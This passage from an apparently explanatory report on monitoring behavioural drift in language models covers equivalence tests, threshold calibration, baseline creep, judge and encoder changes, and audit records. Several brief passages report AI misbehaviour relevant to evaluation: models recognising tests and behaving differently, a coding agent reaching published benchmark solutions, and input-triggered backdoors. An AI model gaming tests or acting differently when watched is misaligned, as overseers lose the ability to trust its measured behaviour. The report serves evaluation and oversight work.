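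They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and tested whether its toxicity had changed by more than a tolerated amount. The lowest tolerance was 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with its temperature and other sampling settings changed. The highest was 0.076, the distance to a copy trained to refuse less. At the low end, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models every time. It flagged each model less often as the tolerance approached that model's distance from the original. The model fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, more so than the copy trained to refuse less.

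In the translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompt. They compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a stronger translation model, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Because the test also flags improvements, an evaluator who gets an alarm still has to check whether the model got better or worse.

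Basing the tolerance on a change that users already accept is practical when nobody can quantify the harm from drift, but it assumes that the accepted change is harmless, which the test doesn't check. The tolerance is also hard to estimate. In one comparison, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and its more heavily altered copies kept rising as the researchers added prompts, until they had used every one available. A test that uses a different amount of data than was used to estimate the tolerance may therefore be stricter or looser than intended. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which affect only inputs with a particular trigger.

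The test starts by assuming that the drift is within the bound, so a long period without an alarm does not prove stability. An evaluator can use the test for continuous monitoring and run a separate equivalence test whenever someone needs positive evidence that the model is still within the bound.

### Thresholds that do not fit the system

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that intervenes when a user trusts it too much or too little. It estimates the user's trust from their ratings and whether they accept its answers, estimates its own trustworthiness from an observer's notes, and intervenes if the gap between the two exceeds a threshold. Such a threshold raises the same problem as a drift bound, although the gap doesn't measure drift.

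Ding and colleagues used pilot sessions to choose thresholds of 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. In the study itself, these thresholds would have triggered an intervention on 103 of 144 steps, or 71.5%. The typical gap was 0.148, about twice the thresholds. A threshold of about 0.15 would have triggered an intervention on only half the steps.

Much of the mismatch was present before anyone used the chatbot. Its trustworthiness started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge exam, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. Every session therefore started with a gap well above the threshold. Measuring the usual gap before setting the threshold would have revealed this. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but triggered interventions on 64.0% of steps, compared with 69.4% for hiring and 82.2% for financial tasks, because the gaps in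 legal tasks were smaller. Ding and colleagues suggest setting future thresholds relative to the gaps that each kind of task produces.

A threshold borrowed from another system can fail in the opposite way, by almost never triggering. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes software that runs teams of AI agents and uses other models to judge their work. The software measures the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between each judge's current and original scores, and suspends the judge if the divergence exceeds a threshold $\Theta$ of 0.877. Bhardwaj attributes this number to AgentAssert, the software that implements the behavioural contracts described earlier, and says it was calibrated on 18,000 agent sessions.

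In the original AgentAssert paper, Bhardwaj instead uses $\Theta$ for a reliability index on which higher is better, and reports values above 0.90 for all seven models tested, from 1,980 sessions. Drift has its own limit, $\delta$. Bhardwaj and colleagues later define $\Theta$ as a weighted sum that rises with compliance and falls with drift. A reliability score seems to have become a limit on divergence, although the origin of the exact figure is unclear.

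A limit of 0.877 is very loose. If JS divergence is measured in nats, it can't exceed 0.693, so the alarm could never go off. In bits, the maximum is 1, and a divergence of 0.877 requires a TV of at least 0.877. A judge that used to approve 90% of answers and now approves 10% would have a divergence of only 0.53 bits, and the software would keep using it. A test with known changes would have exposed the problem.

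### Learning a threshold from labelled cases

Another option is to have experts label examples of acceptable and unacceptable drift, then choose the threshold that separates them best. Sahoo and colleagues did this for their index of drift in a model that revises its own answers. Experts marked which answers had drifted substantially, and the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of drifted cases that raise an alarm. The researchers allowed a different threshold for each kind of task but arrived at 0.44 for code, maths and truthfulness.

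This ties the threshold to human judgements of the system's own answers, which neither CRiDiT's settings nor the borrowed 0.877 did. But the calibration set was very small. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as six tasks in one place and 18 in another, with three rounds of revision each, so it contained at most 54 answers, many of them revisions of one another. If only five answers for one kind of task had drifted, moving the threshold past one of them would change recall by 20 percentage points.

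F1 also doesn't account for the cost of each kind of error. Suppose ten answers have drifted. A low threshold catches nine of them and raises nine false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.64. A high threshold catches five and raises no false alarms, which gives 0.67. The high threshold scores better, although it misses half the drifted answers. If a missed case costs \$10 and a false alarm \$1, the low threshold costs \$19 and the high one \$50. An evaluator who can estimate these costs should choose the threshold that minimises the total, then check it on labelled cases that weren't used to choose it.

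## How a calibrated bound stops being valid

A drift bound applies to one baseline, one set of inputs and one way of scoring answers. If any of these changes, the test still produces a number, but comparing it with the original bound is no longer valid.

### Baselines that move

Many teams compare each new version only with the one before it. Suppose they allow a total variation (TV) of 0.02 per update, and ten updates in a row pass. TV is a metric, so the distance from the original to any later version is at most the sum of the steps between them:

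$$D(f_0,f_{10})\le D(f_0,f_1)+D(f_1,f_2)+\dots+D(f_9,f_{10})\le 10\times0.02=0.20.$$

The model reaches this limit if every update moves it in the same direction, for instance if ten 2-point drops take the refusal rate from 50% to 30%. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 2 points, the total change after ten updates would typically be about 6 points.

KL divergence gives no such limit. In the same example, each of the ten updates has a forward KL of at most 0.001 nats, and together they add up to 0.0085. But the KL from the original to the final version is 0.087, about ten times the sum, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. An evaluator who has only the KL of each update can use Pinsker's inequality to convert each one to a limit on TV, then add these to limit the total TV, here to 0.21.

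Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them rose. The proposed updates alternated between lowering one measure by 2.5 points while raising the other by 1.25 and doing the reverse, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. When the policy compared updates only with the latest approved version, both measures declined substantially. Requiring each update to pass against every previously approved version controlled the decline.

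Comparing only with the original doesn't work well either. In another simulation, where the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsened and improved, this policy did about as badly as approving everything, because a version could lose most of the gains and still beat the original. The evaluator should compare every update with both the original and the latest approved version. The warning sign of creep is a distance from the original that keeps rising while the distance between successive versions stays small.

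### Judges, encoders and test software that change

The measured distance can also jump because the measuring tools have changed. Perspective API is a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore about 100,000 prompts whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*). The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A team that compared old scores with new ones could have concluded that an unchanged model had become much less toxic.

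Using a dated version of a judge may not prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge. The experiment showed a strong effect in May 2026 but none in eight identical runs in June. The paper's inferred explanation is a silent update, which the provider has not confirmed.

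In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They found three kinds of change, each needing a different remedy.

| Change in the judge | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift together | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations | Adjust the scores |
| The ranking changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore all the answers |
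| The scores stop distinguishing | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Zhang and Yang propose checking for the problem with about 200 calls on a fixed sample before a new judge scores anything important. For drift, the simplest remedy is to have the new judge rescore the stored baseline answers, so that one judge scores both versions. But a judge like Mistral Small 3.2 would give almost any two versions nearly identical scores, so the measured drift would be close to zero however much the model had changed. The evaluator should also rescore stored answers from model versions with known changes and check that the distance still reflects those changes.

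When nobody has announced a change, the evaluator has to work out whether the judge or the model has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and regularly has the current judge rescore some of them. The monitored model can't affect these stored answers, so if the judge's scores shift relative to the human ones, the judge has changed. Li tested this by switching the judge from one Gemini model to another. With 200 stored answers and a check after every five new answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 stored answers and a check after every 20, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. In a test with a much harsher judge, the method reacted so slowly with the smaller set that it wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

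An unchanged judge's scores can stop matching people's scores because it is given new kinds of cases (*PromptOps*, 2026). Stored answers can't reveal this, so people have to score some recent answers too.

Embeddings from different encoders aren't directly comparable. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) searched databases of old text embeddings using queries embedded by a newer encoder. The searches achieved 59–72% of the recall possible when the new encoder embedded everything. A small learned conversion raised this to 95–99%, but the remaining errors could still look like drift, so re-embedding the stored answers is safer.

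Agents' scores also depend on the software and hardware that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on the same coding tasks under six sets of computing limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some tasks had crashed for lack of memory, and generous limits also allowed solutions that were otherwise impossible. When the research organisation METR (2026) moved to new test software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and the new. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software. Running the same models and tasks on both versions is the best way to measure the effect of such a change.

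Changes to the analysis can also create apparent drift. METR fits a curve to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the fitting lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Repairing the test questions can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are faulty. After correcting the analysis or removing faulty questions, the evaluator should recompute the baseline from the stored answers.

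### Traffic that changes

An average distance can also change because users start asking for different things. Suppose that in January a model's TV from the baseline is 0.01 on everyday requests and 0.20 on questions about drug doses, which make up 2% of traffic. By June, the TV on dose questions has risen to 0.30 and their share of traffic to 10%. The table gives the average for each combination.

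| | January's distances | June's distances |
|---|---|---|
| January's traffic | 0.0138 | 0.0158 |
| June's traffic | 0.0290 | 0.0390 |

The reported distance rises from 0.0138 to 0.0390, which exceeds the bound of 0.02. With January's traffic held fixed, drift accounts for only 0.0020 of the rise, and the change in traffic accounts for the remaining 0.0232. With June's traffic held fixed, drift accounts for 0.0100, because dose questions carry more weight in June. Both calculations are correct, so the evaluator should choose in advance which traffic weights to hold fixed.

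The average with fixed weights shows whether the model has drifted, while the average with current weights shows how much today's users are affected. In this example, only the average with current weights exceeds the bound. Restoring an earlier version might not help much, since January's version would also exceed the bound on June's traffic. The team would do better to examine how the model handles dose questions.

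Fixed weights can't account for new kinds of request, because the baseline has never answered them. The evaluator has to send these requests to the baseline version while it is still available. Documents that a system retrieves before answering are also part of the input. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that updating these documents can change a product's behaviour without any change to its code, so the evaluator should store the retrieved text with each request.

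METR's results show how much the mix of inputs can matter. When METR changed its software, it also expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

### Test inputs that become known

Developers may train a model on test questions, deliberately or not, and agents can sometimes look up the answers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on a coding benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it could no longer reach published solutions. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

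If a model behaves as before on familiar inputs but differently elsewhere, the measured distance stays small while the true distance grows. Comparing the distance on the old inputs with the distance on fresh ones of the same kind can reveal this. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a new one. The evaluator can prepare for this by collecting the baseline's answers to several extra batches of inputs at the start, then using one new batch at each later test. This doesn't help if the model recognises the fresh inputs as a test too. No choice of distance can solve that problem, because every distance is computed from the model's answers.

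### Changes that someone wanted

A distance doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so an improvement can also exceed the bound. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 made the model much safer in hard mental-health conversations, but the total variation distance between the old and new versions on those conversations was at least 0.65, far above any bound a cautious team would set.

A large change is often not an improvement. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 changes in trust-related benchmark scores between successive generations of open chat models. The average size was 8 points, and 47.5% were for the worse. The evaluator should therefore pair the distance with signed changes in important outcomes, such as the rate of harmful answers. When an update breaks the bound, they can list the requests on which the outcome changed and have someone inspect them. *RADE* treats such a list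 as a guide to what needs inspection, not as proof of failure.

If the change is welcome, the team can evaluate the new version in full and approve it as a new baseline. They then have to measure its noise floor again and check the bound. Re-approval could also allow creep, so the rates of harmful answers should still have fixed limits based on the original version. The overall distance from the original is less useful after a large deliberate change, because it includes both the approved difference and any later drift.

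### Errors that add up over many versions

False alarms add up over repeated tests, as they do over many groups of inputs, and testing after every new observation makes the problem much worse. Li found that a common method, which repeatedly applies an ordinary 5% test to the most recent scores, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's own method, which uses bets like those of Richter and colleagues, raised one on 3%.

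Wrong approvals add up in the same way. If every proposed version is unacceptable and each has probability $\eta$ of passing, the chance that at least one of $G$ versions passes is $1-(1-\eta)^G$. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that analyse data. One of these agents decides whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product, and it should wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time.

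For each proposed version, their method proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the version, including its model, prompts, tools and memory.
2. Simulate new datasets in which the products are not equivalent.
3. Count how often the version wrongly declares equivalence, and compute an upper confidence limit on this error rate.
4. Deploy the version only if the limit is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario.

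The confidence limits become stricter with each update because update $r$ gets a share $6/(\pi^2r^2)$ of a fixed error budget. Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, the shares add up to no more than the whole budget, however many updates there are. With the study's settings, the chance of ever deploying a version whose error rate exceeds 4.52% in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%.

Sun and colleagues ran 20 trials of ten updates each, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing the updates. With no validation, the error rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for an agent that decides whether to launch product features. With their method, the error rate never exceeded 4.5% in the tested scenarios, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that an ideal choice of updates would give. When one stored set of datasets was reused instead, a version with an error rate above 5% passed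 in 20% of the drug trials, because the errors occurred in scenarios outside the stored set.

An evaluator can apply the same budget to equivalence tests for drift. With a total budget of 5%, the first update's test would use a significance level of 3.0% and the tenth's a level of 0.03%. The tenth test would need about 2.2 times as much data as the first to give an unchanged model the same chance of passing. Feng and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative, which limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. When old tests leave the window, their share of the budget becomes available for new ones.

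The guarantee for AI analysts covers only the simulated scenarios, and it assumes that a version can't distinguish simulated data from real data. Simulation also required few resources in these experiments because fixed code did the calculations. For a chatbot, the evaluator would have to collect new inputs and answers for every update.

### Systems that learn while in use

Some future systems may update their weights as they serve users, leaving no fixed version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. Testing could also change such a system if it learned from the test questions.

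One option is to copy the system at regular intervals, switch off learning in the copy and measure its distance from the original baseline. A metric also helps to schedule these measurements. A system at a distance of 0.03 that has never moved more than 0.004 in a week should take at least five weeks to reach a bound of 0.05, provided it doesn't start to change faster. Sun and colleagues go further and freeze an agent's memory between approved versions. This means there is again a fixed system to test, but the agent can't use what it learns until the next approval. The Initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned.

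### A record that another person can audit

An auditor needs enough information to repeat the calculation and check whether the bound still applies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show how a small omission can prevent this. Their software recorded a vote for option A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict, but it did not log how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of a large shift in their results came from the judges' debate and how much from the software. They recommend keeping raw outputs and reporting how many answers were readable and the rule for handling unreadable ones.

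Raw answers are also necessary because old models can't always be rerun. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its new test, partly because some were no longer available. The record below uses invented entries for the refusal curve in the running example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 200 requests at each of 11 risk grades, with fixed grades and equal weights; two unused batches in reserve |
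| Settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature 1, reasoning off; judge version and rule for unreadable answers |
| Distance | Largest gap between the fitted refusal curves, with the slope fixed at 1; signed change in the midpoint reported beside it |
| Sample sizes | 2,200 answers from the original baseline and 2,200 from the current version |
| Noise floor | 0.05, the 95th percentile in null tests spread over two weeks |
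| Response to known changes | 0.12 for a system prompt that moves the midpoint by half a grade |
| Bound | 0.10 from the original baseline; an update passes if the measured gap is below 0.06 |
| Date of recalibration | December 1, 2026; next due March 1, 2027, or after any change to the inputs, settings, judge or approved baseline |
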